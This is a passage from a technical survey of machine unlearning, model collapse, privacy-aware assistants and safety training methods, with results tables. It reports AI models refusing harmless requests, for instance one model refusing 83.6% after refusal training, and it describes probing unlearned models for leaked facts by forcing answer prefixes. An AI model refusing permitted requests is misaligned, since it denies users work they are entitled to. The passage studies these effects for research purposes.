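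If a developer starts each request from the last edited model and freezes that model as the new teacher, the procedure becomes a periodic refresh. UNDIAL would subtract γ a second time from any passage that appears in two requests, as in the five-token example. SHRED's simpler version would set the same target of zero as before. Even so, any damage from the first request becomes part of the target for the second, which may be why the ability of SHRED's model declined over the three rounds but not over one long run.

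### A classifier that claims to need no early stopping

Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, make image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats, by training them towards a target that changes as the model does. For each picture of a cat, the target is the current model's probabilities with "cat" set to zero and the rest rescaled to sum to 100%. If the model first gives a picture 80% for cat and 10% for dog, the target for dog is 50%. Seo, Kim and Han argue that the model and its target reach an equilibrium, so developers do not need to stop training early.

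The formula is not quite usable as written, because it is a KL divergence with the student first. That is infinite whenever the student gives "cat" any probability, since the target gives it none. The code presumably reverses the order or replaces zero with a very small number. With the order reversed, the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the student's probability of "cat". Unlike in gradient ascent, the gradient shrinks toward zero as the model forgets. But the loss depends only on p, so it would be just as low if the model moved all the probability of "cat" to "dog".

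Two other parts of the method limit this. A second loss moves the model's internal representations of the forgotten pictures towards those of the retained classes. In a recovery phase after every epoch of forgetting, the model also trains for one epoch on retained pictures with their correct labels, which cannot drift because they don't come from the model.

Seo and colleagues measured how much the model still encoded about the forgotten class by training a simple classifier on its internal representations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this classifier recognised 92.9% of the forgotten class before unlearning and 66.4% afterwards, compared with 65.4% for a retrained model. Accuracy on the retained classes was 92.3%, compared with 92.1% for the retrained model. With the moving target but without the second loss, accuracy was 71.1% on the forgotten class and 92.3%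 on the retained classes, so the moving target accounted for much of the drop on the forgotten class, but not all of it.

The evidence about early stopping comes from a single plot. With the full method, accuracy on forgotten and retained classes quickly levelled off and stayed level with extra training. With gradient ascent, it changed suddenly and got worse. However, the gradient ascent in the plot had no recovery phase. Seo and colleagues also tested a version that alternated with training on retained pictures, which finished with 91.6% accuracy on the retained classes, against 90.2% without the alternation, but they left it out of the plot. The method as a whole seems to tolerate extra training on this task, but the plot doesn't show whether the moving target would do so without regular correction from labelled pictures.

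## Training on a model's own answers until private facts disappear

A developer can also make a language model forget by training it on its own answers, without editing its token probabilities. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Partial Model Collapse (PMC). PMC deliberately uses model collapse, the loss of variety in a series of models that each train on the previous one's output.

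### How resampling removes rare answers

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. We draw ten answers, set the new probabilities to the shares in that sample, and repeat. The 5% answer is missing from the first sample with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. A missing answer gets a probability of zero, so it can't appear in any later sample.

| Original probability | Chance of loss within one round | Within two rounds | Chance of becoming the only answer |
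|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | under 0.001% | 0.08% | 70% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 16% | 25% |
| 5% | 60% | 72% | 5% |

Rare answers tend to disappear first, but the process continues until only one answer is left. The last column follows from a general result in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) that an answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability. Larger samples slow the loss. With 100 answers per round, the 5% answer has a 0.6% chance of disappearing in the first round. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

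Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

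Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected from the example. But they also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Resampling cannot create new answers, so this text came from errors in training. The experiment may also overstate the effect of finite samples, because it generated text with beam search, which reduces variety on its own by searching for the most probable continuation.

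### Replacing the original data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that collapse happens because each new dataset replaces the old one. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories, had it write a new set of stories, trained a fresh model, and repeated this:

| Model | Training data | Loss on held-out stories |
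|---|---|---|
| First | Original stories | 1.82 |
| Fourth | Only the third model's stories | 2.39 |
| Fourth | Only the third model's stories, four times as many | 2.18 |
| Fourth | Original stories and all those generated since | 1.74 |

The third row matters because later models also train on more data as the collection grows. Adding more generated stories helped a little, but only keeping the originals prevented the decline.

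For linear regression, the error can be calculated exactly. If the first model's error is E, replacing the data gives an error of nE after n rounds. Accumulating the data gives E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below 1.65E however many rounds are run. With accumulation, the error of an image generator trained on faces still rose, but much more slowly than with replacement.

These results suggest that a developer can confine collapse to one subject by repeatedly replacing the answers to private questions with the model's own, while continuing to train on the original answers to everything else.

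### Partial Model Collapse, step by step

PMC selects among the samples because resampling alone would be a poor way to remove a private fact. If a model gives the private answer 90% of the time, that answer has a 90% chance of being the one that remains.

The developer supplies a forget set of questions without answers and a retain set of questions with correct answers. Before training, the original model answers each forget question once, always choosing the most probable next token. Each training step then runs as follows:

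1. Sample several answers to each forget question in the batch from the current model, usually between 5 and 20.
2. Score each answer as 1 minus its ROUGE-L overlap with the original model's answer. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
3. Keep the answer with the highest score, or the first one drawn if there is a tie.
4. Compute the ordinary next-token loss on that answer, as if it were correct.
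5. Add λ times the same loss on the retain questions and their correct answers, and update the model.

Suppose the model gives the private answer with probability p, and every other answer scores higher. Selection keeps the private answer only if all n samples contain it, which happens with probability pⁿ. If n = 5 and the model learned the distribution of selected answers perfectly in each round, the probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.59, then to 0.07, then to 0.000002.

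The developer supplies only the question and the model trains on its own answers, so the true private answer is never a training target. But early in training, every sampled answer may contain the private fact, in which case the selected answer does too. The score also depends on the original model's answer, which nearly reproduced the private one in the main tests, with an average overlap of 0.92 to 0.99. The developer therefore still has to handle the private text, although the model is not trained to imitate it or trained directly against it.

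PMC's training texts change as the student does, but its goal is absolute in the terms of the one-number model, because its score measures distance from a fixed answer and cannot exceed 1. Scholten and colleagues also tried restarting the process with the edited model's answers as the new reference, which is a periodic refresh with a relative goal. This sometimes caused a second collapse.

### What the convergence result covers

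Let r be an answer's score and r\* the highest possible score. Scholten and colleagues prove that, for every forget question, the average of e^r over the model's answers converges to e^(r\*) and its variance falls to zero. They assume that:

- the original model gives some probability to answers that score r\*;
- no question belongs to both the forget set and the retain set;
- the model can represent any distribution of answers, and each round fits its target exactly, as if from unlimited samples.

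The proof relies on Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They showed that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

(n − 1)/n × Var(e^r)/e^(r\*)

The model therefore keeps forgetting private facts as long as some of its answers score better than others. A model that always gave the private answer would never start to forget it.

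The last assumption removes the finite samples that cause ordinary model collapse. Selection drives convergence in the theorem, and the method is closer to reinforcement learning than its name suggests. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with a very large number of samples per round, the probability of an answer x after t rounds is proportional to p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the original model. Reinforcement learning gives the same distribution if it penalises the KL divergence from the original model with a weight of 1/t.

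In the limit, only the top-scoring answers remain, in their original proportions. Lee and colleagues aim for the same kind of distribution in *ThinkSafe* when they filter out unsafe answers. So in theory, many different answers can remain. Finite sampling would reduce their variety further. The experiments also select more sharply, because they always take the highest-scoring answer, whereas the theorem allows a random choice that favours high scores.

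The theorem also guarantees only a high score. An empty reply and a string of nonsense both score 1.

### Forgetting, ability and leakage

The main tests used TOFU, the set of 4,000 questions about invented authors. Scholten and colleagues trained three models on all the questions and then had them forget 400. They compared PMC with gradient ascent (with and without a retain loss), NPO, a simplified NPO, and two ways of training the model to answer "I don't know". They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method, but the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, needed too much compute for some of the comparisons.

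PMC gave the best trade-off between forgetting and retained knowledge on all three models, according to plots of word overlap with the correct answers. With Llama 3.2 3B, the average score peaked within 50 training steps. The edited models' answers were mostly invented facts, gibberish or general refusals such as "The answer is not available". Llama usually learned to end its answer immediately, leaving it empty.

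General ability changed little, except for Phi-1.5 on the easier science questions:

| Model | Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 44.6 → 42.8 | 76.2 → 68.9 | 41.7 → 40.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7 → 43.4 | 73.8 → 72.3 | 60.4 → 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8 → 60.3 | 83.5 → 84.2 | 71.5 → 69.3 |

*Percentage of correct answers before and after.*

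The "before" scores come from models that had not yet learned the TOFU questions, so learning them may have caused some of the losses.

To test for leakage, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each forgotten question and kept the one closest to the truth. They repeated the test after forcing each answer to begin with "The answer is:". Models trained to say "I don't know" did well in the first test but revealed much more in the second. PMC leaked least in both, and almost none of its answers resembled the truth. But this test used Llama, so PMC may have leaked less partly because it often gives empty answers.

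PMC also avoided two side effects of NPO. NPO often made the correct answer the least likely option in a multiple-choice question, so an attacker could find it by picking that option. NPO also lowered the probability of forget-set words in unrelated Wikipedia text by an average of 0.12. With PMC, these changes in probability were small and centred on zero.

Other researchers found equally strong forgetting but a much higher cost. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested TOFU on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They measured how often at least one of several sampled answers implied the correct one:

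| Model | Leakage with 1 answer | Leakage with 128 answers | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

PMC's score for retained knowledge fell by more than a third. The retrained model had never seen the facts, but it often guessed correctly at least once in 128 attempts. PMC leaked far less than that, so it doesn't behave like a model without the knowledge. Scholten and colleagues say they did not aim to make it behave like one.

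RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. It also samples from the current model, but when an answer leaks, it adds that answer to the forget set and trains against it. Its better results on both measures suggest that PMC's loss of retained knowledge was avoidable, at least on this benchmark.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applied PMC to coding models that recommend nonexistent software packages. In a model with 7 billion parameters, PMC reduced the share of invented names from 21.2% to 11.8%, but the average coding score fell from 67.0 to 51.7. Gradient ascent reduced the share to 7.2% with almost no loss in coding score. The drop under PMC is hard to explain, because PMC hardly changed the model's predictions on ordinary code. PMC also suits this task less well than it suits TOFU, since nobody can list in advance all the questions that lead to invented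 names.

### What keeps the collapse partial

The correct answers in the retain set are an external reference, and they do the job of the original stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment. A simplified version of PMC makes their effect easy to calculate. In each round, the new model is a mixture of the previous model, with weight 1/(1 + α), and the retain data, with weight α/(1 + α). After t rounds, the original model's share is

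(1/(1 + α))^t

With α = 1, only 0.1% is left after ten rounds. Everything missing from the retain data disappears, whether it is private or not. Without any retain data, repeated sampling would eventually leave a single answer.

PMC limits this loss by sampling answers only to the forget questions. However, its training objective has no term for questions outside both sets, such as the science questions in the ability tests. The model keeps its answers to these questions only to the extent that training on the two sets does not change them.

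Raising λ, the weight on the retain data, preserved more knowledge but weakened forgetting. The lowest value tested was 0.5, so these tests do not show what happens to a language model without the retain loss. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes sampling more random, improved forgetting, but temperatures above 1.5 damaged retained knowledge. In one set of runs, Phi-1.5 needed ten samples per question to reach the maximum score, and did so only in the eighth epoch. With fewer samples, it settled on answers that still shared words with the original ones.

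Retained knowledge dropped sharply in the epoch when the answers to the forget questions collapsed, then recovered quickly. The theorem does not predict this drop because it assumes that each question is independent, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. The recovery is probably due to the retain data. Once the model reliably gives an empty or fixed reply to the forget questions, those replies produce almost no gradient, while the retain loss continues to correct the damage. A developer who stopped training during the drop would release a much weaker model.

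Spracklen and colleagues trained a model to raise the probability of real package names in its answers and lower that of invented ones. Their first version applied no loss to the other tokens, and the model's coding ability fell severely. Adding ordinary training on those tokens solved the problem. The current version of the model had written them, so preserving its other behaviour did not require text from outside.

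The method also failed when they generated new answers after every epoch, but it worked when they trained on each batch for at least ten epochs before replacing it. PMC succeeded on TOFU with constantly changing samples, so the need to reuse each batch may depend on the task or the loss.

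## Frozen, current and averaged teachers compared

ESD and SDD differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of a moving teacher. Two studies from 2026 change only the teacher, and their results differ. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, trained image classifiers to forget some of their training images and found that frozen, current-model and EMA teachers gave nearly the same results. *It Takes Two* trained language models to judge when to share private information, and found that an EMA teacher clearly beat a frozen one, while training with the current model as the teacher went wrong within a few epochs.

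### ReGUn: a target from pictures the model has never seen

Mirlach and colleagues argue that a model should treat a forgotten picture as it treats any new picture. Training it to be wrong about the picture goes too far, because a model retrained without that picture would often still classify it correctly. Their method, ReGUn, takes its target from held-out pictures, which the model has never trained on. Each step runs as follows:

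1. Draw a batch of pictures to forget and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw the same number of held-out pictures from each class.
3. Run the teacher on the held-out pictures and average its predictions into one distribution.
4. Train the student to match that distribution on every forgotten picture in the batch, and to give the correct labels for a batch of retained pictures.

The average covers the whole batch, so the target for a forgotten picture of a cat also draws on pictures of other classes. On CIFAR-10, a random batch of 128 pictures contains about 13 from each of the ten classes, so the target gives every class a probability of roughly 10%, whatever the forgotten picture shows. Training on the retained pictures counteracts this, and in the tests the student still classified most of the forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

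### Membership inference

Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model has forgotten a picture, so the researchers also used membership inference, an attack for detecting whether an example was in the training data. It works because models are usually more confident about examples they trained on. The attack divides the model's probability for the correct label by the average probability from four models trained without the forgotten pictures. Its score is the chance that a random forgotten picture has a higher ratio than a random picture from outside the training data, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

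A score far below 50% is also a failure, because an attacker can look for pictures the model is unusually unsure about. Bad Teacher, an older method, trains the student to copy an incompetent model on the forgotten pictures. It scored 25% in one test, which reveals as much as 75% would. A score of 50% doesn't prove the model has forgotten everything, because a better attack might still succeed.

### Five teachers for the same student

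Mirlach and colleagues compared five teachers on two tasks, using a small network on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. One teacher was a model retrained without the forgotten pictures, and a developer would not normally have such a model. The table shows the results, in percent, of forgetting 10% of the training pictures. "Forgotten" and "New" are the accuracies on forgotten and new pictures.

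| Model | CIFAR-10: Forgotten | New | Membership | Tiny-ImageNet: Forgotten | New | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 94.3 | 59.5 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 86.4 |
| Retrained | 94.3 | 93.8 | 50.2 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| ReGUn, frozen teacher | 97.3 | 90.6 | 50.5 | 63.0 | 52.7 | 49.9 |
| ReGUn, EMA, m = 0.999 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| ReGUn, EMA, m = 0.99 | 95.9 | 89.4 | 50.7 | 63.0 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
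| ReGUn, current model | 96.3 | 89.8 | 51.0 | 63.6 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| ReGUn, retrained teacher | 97.1 | 90.5 | 50.5 | 63.0 | 52.1 | 50.0 |

With every teacher, the attack did little better than guessing. Every teacher also lowered accuracy on new pictures compared with retraining, by 3 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 7 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 1% and 50% of the pictures forgotten. They summarised each result as the average distance from the retrained model on four measures: membership inference, and accuracy on retained, forgotten and new pictures. The frozen teacher had the smallest distance, or tied for it, in four of the six tests and was at most 0.1 points behind the best in the other two.

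Most of the differences between frozen and moving teachers are no larger than the variation across three repeated runs. The clearest exception is Tiny-ImageNet with half the pictures forgotten, where the distance was 1.34 points for the frozen teacher, about 1.5 for both EMA teachers and 1.79 for the current model. We would expect drift to produce this order, and this was also the longest run, but the effect is less than half a point.

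### Why a retrained teacher brought so little

In ReGUn, a retrained teacher can produce the same target as the frozen original, even though the retrained model is the one unlearning is meant to imitate. ReGUn runs the teacher on held-out pictures, which neither model has trained on, and averages the predictions. Suppose the frozen teacher gives two unseen cats a 95% and a 65% probability of being cats, and the retrained teacher gives them 65% and 95%. The average is 80% for both teachers.

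Mirlach and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL, to measure how much of the disagreement remained after averaging. About 2.7% remained on CIFAR-10 and 10% to 11% on Tiny-ImageNet. Replacing the frozen teacher with the retrained one changed the target less than drawing another batch of held-out images did.

The differences between the two teachers do not cancel when a developer removes a whole class from the training data. A model retrained without cats will misclassify every cat, while the original recognises most of them, so the teachers differ in the same direction on most cat pictures. The retrained teacher performed better in that test.

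The number of held-out pictures could matter far more than the choice of teacher. When half of Tiny-ImageNet was forgotten, using only a thousandth of the held-out pictures widened the gap with a retrained model from 1.4 points to 6.4. With a hundredth of them, the gap was still 1.4.

### Sharing only what suits the setting

*It Takes Two* defines privacy as contextual integrity, which means that information should flow only where the norms of the setting allow it. In one example, a user asks an assistant to book a hotel room. The assistant can see her name, travel dates, room preference, blood pressure medication and insurance number, but it should give the hotel only the first three. Some of these choices would be different at a doctor's office.

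The training data consists of 590 invented tasks, each with labels for what the assistant may and may not share. The model first writes a short explanation of each label, such as why a hotel doesn't need information about medication. These explanations become the privileged context for two teachers with the same weights. One teacher gets the reasons for sharing the permitted items, and the other gets the reasons for withholding the rest. The student writes an answer without either set of reasons, and at each token the loss averages the reverse KL divergences from the two teachers.

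For fixed teachers, this is equivalent to matching a single target:

target ∝ √(P_share × P_withhold)

Suppose the assistant can next mention the travel dates, mention the medication or end the message. The sharing teacher gives these options 60%, 30% and 10%, and the withholding teacher gives them 30%, 1% and 69%. The combined target is about 57%, 7% and 35%. An ordinary average would give the medication 15.5%, but the product keeps an option likely only if both teachers give it substantial probability. With a moving teacher the equivalence is only approximate, and the error grows with the update rate.

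The tests of different teachers used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Teacher | Shared nothing forbidden | Shared everything needed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.1 | 65.8 | 36.2 |
| Frozen | 74.0 | 65.2 | 47.1 |
| EMA, m = 0.9999 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 48.8 |
| EMA, m = 0.999 | 85.2 | 64.1 | 55.3 |
| EMA, m = 0.99 | 89.0 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
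| Frozen, separate 32-billion-parameter model | 75.9 | 66.0 | 51.2 |

Faster averaging gave better results throughout this range. But when the teacher was the current student at every step, performance degraded significantly after a few epochs. *It Takes Two* gives no scores for that run. It reports that training was less stable with m = 0.99 than with m = 0.999, and it uses 0.999 in its main experiments despite the lower scores. The best setting in the table may therefore be close to one that fails.

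The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of 66 tasks, so they would not show a decline later in a run. The test set is also small, with 73 tasks and five answers per task, and the main EMA teacher led the frozen one by 30 answers out of 365. The steady improvement across the three update rates makes it less likely that this lead is due to chance.

Averaging the weights worked better than mixing the student's current logits into the teacher's, which also lets the teacher follow the student. Logit mixing without EMA left the share of fully correct answers at 47.1%, the same as with the frozen teacher.

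The larger model, used as an external teacher, scored lower than the moving self-teacher. *It Takes Two* attributes this to a mismatch between the larger model's writing style and the student's. However, the larger model was frozen, and it did 4 points better than the frozen self-teacher. Who wrote the training answers made a bigger difference. When the student wrote them and the larger model supplied the token probabilities, 51.2% of the student's answers met both conditions, compared with 40.0% when the student imitated answers written by the larger model.

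The improvement from the main EMA teacher carried over only partly to a test in which the model acts through tools. The model leaked sensitive information in 47.1% of cases, down from 56.6%.

### A small teacher that never saw the forgotten pictures

A developer can also avoid the original model's predictions by training a new teacher. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, do this to fix a problem with methods that assign random labels to forgotten pictures or use gradient ascent on them. These methods do most damage to pictures that resemble the forgotten ones. For gradient ascent in linear regression, they prove that the extra squared error on a retained example x_q, after forgetting x_f, is approximately proportional to

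⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

The inner product ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures how far the two examples' numerical descriptions point in the same direction. Doubling it quadruples the damage.

If the forgotten examples have random labels, training on all the retained data can repair the model's predictions on that data. In this analysis, however, it does not repair predictions on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. The forgotten examples need the right target from the start, which would be the retrained model's predictions.

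Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, approximates those predictions with less computation. In the main test, the model had to forget half of its training pictures of couches from CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes. The researchers selected the 1,000 retained pictures most similar to the forgotten ones and trained a small network on them from scratch. They then trained the model to match that network's predictions for the forgotten couches and the correct labels for the retained pictures. The process took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

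| Source of the target for forgotten couches | Accuracy on forgotten couches | On retained couches | On new couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, for comparison | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% |
| Labels of similar retained pictures | 67.1% | 98.1% | 42.0% |
| Small teacher, similar pictures | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| Small teacher, random retained pictures | 20.0% | 97.6% | 37.6% |
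| Teacher using the old model's features | 99.4% | 99.6% | 65.2% |

The small teacher trained on similar pictures came closest to retraining overall, although it somewhat reduced accuracy on new couches. It did less well when the model had to forget 90% of the couches, with 75.6% accuracy on those left in the training data, compared with 98.8% after retraining.

The last row is the most informative for self-distillation. That teacher was a small classifier trained on the same 1,000 retained pictures, but its input was the old model's features (its internal representation of each picture) instead of the pictures themselves. The classifier had never trained on the forgotten couches, yet it recognised 98.5% of them, because the old model had learned features that identified them as couches. The student copied these predictions and forgot almost nothing. Among teachers trained from scratch, size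 hardly mattered, and one with the same architecture as the student gave almost the same result as the small one.

### Explaining the different verdicts

The length of training explains little of the disagreement. ReGUn's shortest runs were too short to test a moving teacher, because forgetting 1% of CIFAR-10 takes about 40 steps, after which the original weights still make up 96% of an EMA teacher with m = 0.999. But forgetting half of Tiny-ImageNet takes about 7,000 steps, and the current-model teacher still worked. In *It Takes Two*, the current-model teacher failed within a few epochs of 295 steps each. This comparison is rough because steps in the two studies are not equal in size, but a longer run is clearly not enough to cause failure.

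Whether the teacher is frozen, current or averaged probably matters less than whether it makes its predictions on the data that training is changing. In *It Takes Two*, the teacher continues the student's own answer to the same task, so a change in the student immediately changes the target for that kind of answer. In ReGUn, a change in the student affects the target only if it also alters predictions on other pictures and survives averaging. The original model's knowledge spoiled the target when Dolgova and Stich applied its features to the forgotten pictures, but did little harm when Mirlach and colleagues ran the whole model on unseen ones. Mirlach and colleagues also found that the original and retrained models disagreed 1.3 to 1.7 times as much about forgotten pictures as about held-out ones on CIFAR-10, and 2.7 to 4.0 times as much on Tiny-ImageNet.

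A current-model teacher can work on the data being changed, as *Unilogit* showed with news articles. That test included a retain loss. ReGUn has one too, and in its comparison of teachers the correct labels for retained pictures carried 70% to 90% of the weight. *It Takes Two* has no retain loss. Its labels reach the student only through the teachers' explanations, so nothing outside the loop corrects errors in the teachers' weights. Running ReGUn with a current-model teacher and no retained pictures would show how much of its stability comes from the labels on those pictures.

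None of this explains why the frozen teacher did so much worse than the EMA teacher in *It Takes Two*. The difference is in how much the teacher itself needs to improve. The privacy teachers had to apply the explanations correctly in a full answer, and they got better at this as training went on, whereas a frozen copy keeps its early mistakes. ReGUn's teacher only has to treat unseen pictures as unseen, which the original model already does. A frozen teacher was good enough for ReGUn even though accuracy on forgotten pictures fell from 100% to 63% on Tiny-ImageNet, so how far the student has to move doesn't explain the difference either.

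A frozen teacher stops the student before it reaches the right answer, as in the one-number example where the target is halfway between the teacher and the right answer. The shift should fade here too, because the explanations contain the correct decisions. But every moving teacher in that example eventually reaches the right answer, so the example does not predict the current-model teacher's failure. Random errors that feed back into the target could explain this failure.

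## Teaching refusal with the model's own safety-prompted answers

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at mathematics, science and programming. Researchers call this loss the safety tax and study it mainly in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Lee and colleagues tested a method that trains a model on refusals preceded by the same fixed piece of reasoning. When they applied it to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 45.0% to 40.6%. The model also refused 83.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 5.2%.

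The size of the tax depends partly on where the training target comes from. SafeChain trains on another model's answers, while ThinkSafe (Lee et al.) trains on the model's own filtered answers. In OPSA (Fu et al.), the student writes the answers, and a frozen copy of the student, given a safety instruction, supplies target probabilities for every token.

### Answers from another model

SafeChain pairs 40,000 harmful and harmless requests with safe answers from a larger model, including its reasoning. Fu and colleagues say this model has 70 billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues say it is DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion.

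Lee and colleagues trained seven models on these answers. Average reasoning scores fell by 5.1 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 3.9 for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for R1-Distill-8B. They rose by 2.6 points for Qwen3-8B and hardly changed for the other three models. Two of those three had previously learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so its style may already have been close to their own.

Training on another model's answers can also make a student less safe. On StrongReject, a set of harmful prompts, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 4.5% of requests before training on SafeChain and 39.0% after. Fu and colleagues saw a smaller rise on the same set, from 5.3% to 19.6%. The most likely reason is that Qwen3-8B was already more cautious than the answers it learned to copy.

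### ThinkSafe: the model's own answers, filtered

ThinkSafe depends on the refusal instruction placed before each harmful request in the frozen original model's prompt. Lee and colleagues tried removing the instruction, sampling five answers to each request, and keeping the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing this filter, but one that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. The training set therefore consists mostly of requests that the model already handles well. On Qwen3-8B, this version had an average failure rate (harmful answers and needless refusals together) of 21.3%, slightly worse than the original model's 19.6%. ThinkSafe lowered the rate to 4.5%.

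The reasoning before each refusal usually matters too. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the training answers, R1-Distill-8B's failure rate after training was 33.7% instead of 19.1%, and its reasoning score was 3.5 points lower. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without the reasoning, but its reasoning score still fell.

To test whether a model's own answers are better training data than those of a similar model, Lee and colleagues gave the same refusal instruction to other models and trained on their answers. Training Qwen3-1.7B on answers from R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size from another family, cut its reasoning score by 22.6 points. When R1-Distill-1.5B trained on Qwen's answers, its safety failure rate fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own. But its reasoning got worse with Qwen's answers and improved by 3.5 points with its own.

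Using larger models from the same family to write the training answers brought no consistent benefit. Lee and colleagues summarise the results as the change in reasoning divided by the gain in safety. For Qwen3-0.6B, this ratio was negative whether the model trained on its own answers or a larger model's, so reasoning declined in every case. For R1-Distill-1.5B, the model's own answers gave the best ratio. The ratio can be misleading because a model whose answers barely improve safety can still score well.

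### OPSA: scoring the student's own answers

When the student writes an answer y to a request q, OPSA's loss compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's at every position:

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( p₀(· | c, q, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(· | q, y₍<t₎) ) ]

Here p₀ is the frozen original, p_θ is the student, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer the student has written so far, and c is an instruction that only the teacher sees. For a harmful request, c is an instruction to refuse briefly and not to give partial help or discuss the request "from an academic perspective". For a harmless request, c is an instruction to answer fully, without refusals or disclaimers.

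Each instruction also indicates whether the request is harmful, because the developer has labelled every request in advance. The student therefore has to learn a judgement that the teacher doesn't have to make. The label partly takes the place of the correct solution that a teacher would have for a mathematics problem.

Qwen3-0.6B gave fewer harmful answers when trained with this forward KL alone than with the mixture of forward and reverse KL used in the main experiments (11.8% vs. 15.4%), but it refused more harmless requests (10.3% vs. 6.4%). Fu and colleagues chose the mixture because users notice needless refusals most.

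The OPSA paper argues that the method preserves reasoning because it changes only the part of an answer where the model decides whether to comply. In 500 answers to harmful requests by the original Qwen3-0.6B, the gap between the model and the instructed teacher was largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here". ThinkSafe's loss gives every token the same weight. After training, OPSA's student was closer to the teacher than ThinkSafe's, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because OPSA trains directly on that teacher's probabilities.

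### Choosing the instruction by its flip rate

If the instruction does not change the teacher's behaviour, the student has nothing to learn from it. Fu and colleagues measure the change with the teacher flip rate:

flip rate(c) = (harmful requests answered unsafely without c and safely with c) / (all harmful requests)

This requires no training, only a safety classifier and two answers to each request. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and used the one with the highest flip rate. To check that the rate predicts the outcome of training, they trained three small models with three of the instructions, using only 96 harmful requests:

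| Model | Flip rate | Harmful answers after training (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (WildBenign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| | 71% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| | 78% | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| | 58% | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| | 66% | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9% | 75.8% | 4.1% |
| | 35% | 40.1% | 16.6% |
| | 54% | 34.7% | 16.5% |

Within each model, a higher flip rate always went with fewer harmful answers, a rank correlation of −1. Each correlation is weak evidence on its own, because three instructions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The three models also don't confirm the pattern independently, because they all used the same three instructions, which ranked in the same order each time.

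In the last column, over-refusal rises with the flip rate, at least between the weakest instruction and the two stronger ones, although Fu and colleagues state that it did not. An instruction that makes the teacher refuse more reliably seems to make the student refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

### The comparison on five models

The main test trained five reasoning models on all 40,000 SafeChain requests. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusing harmless requests. The reasoning score averages five tests of mathematics, science and programming. Each cell gives safety first and reasoning second:

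| Model | Original | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
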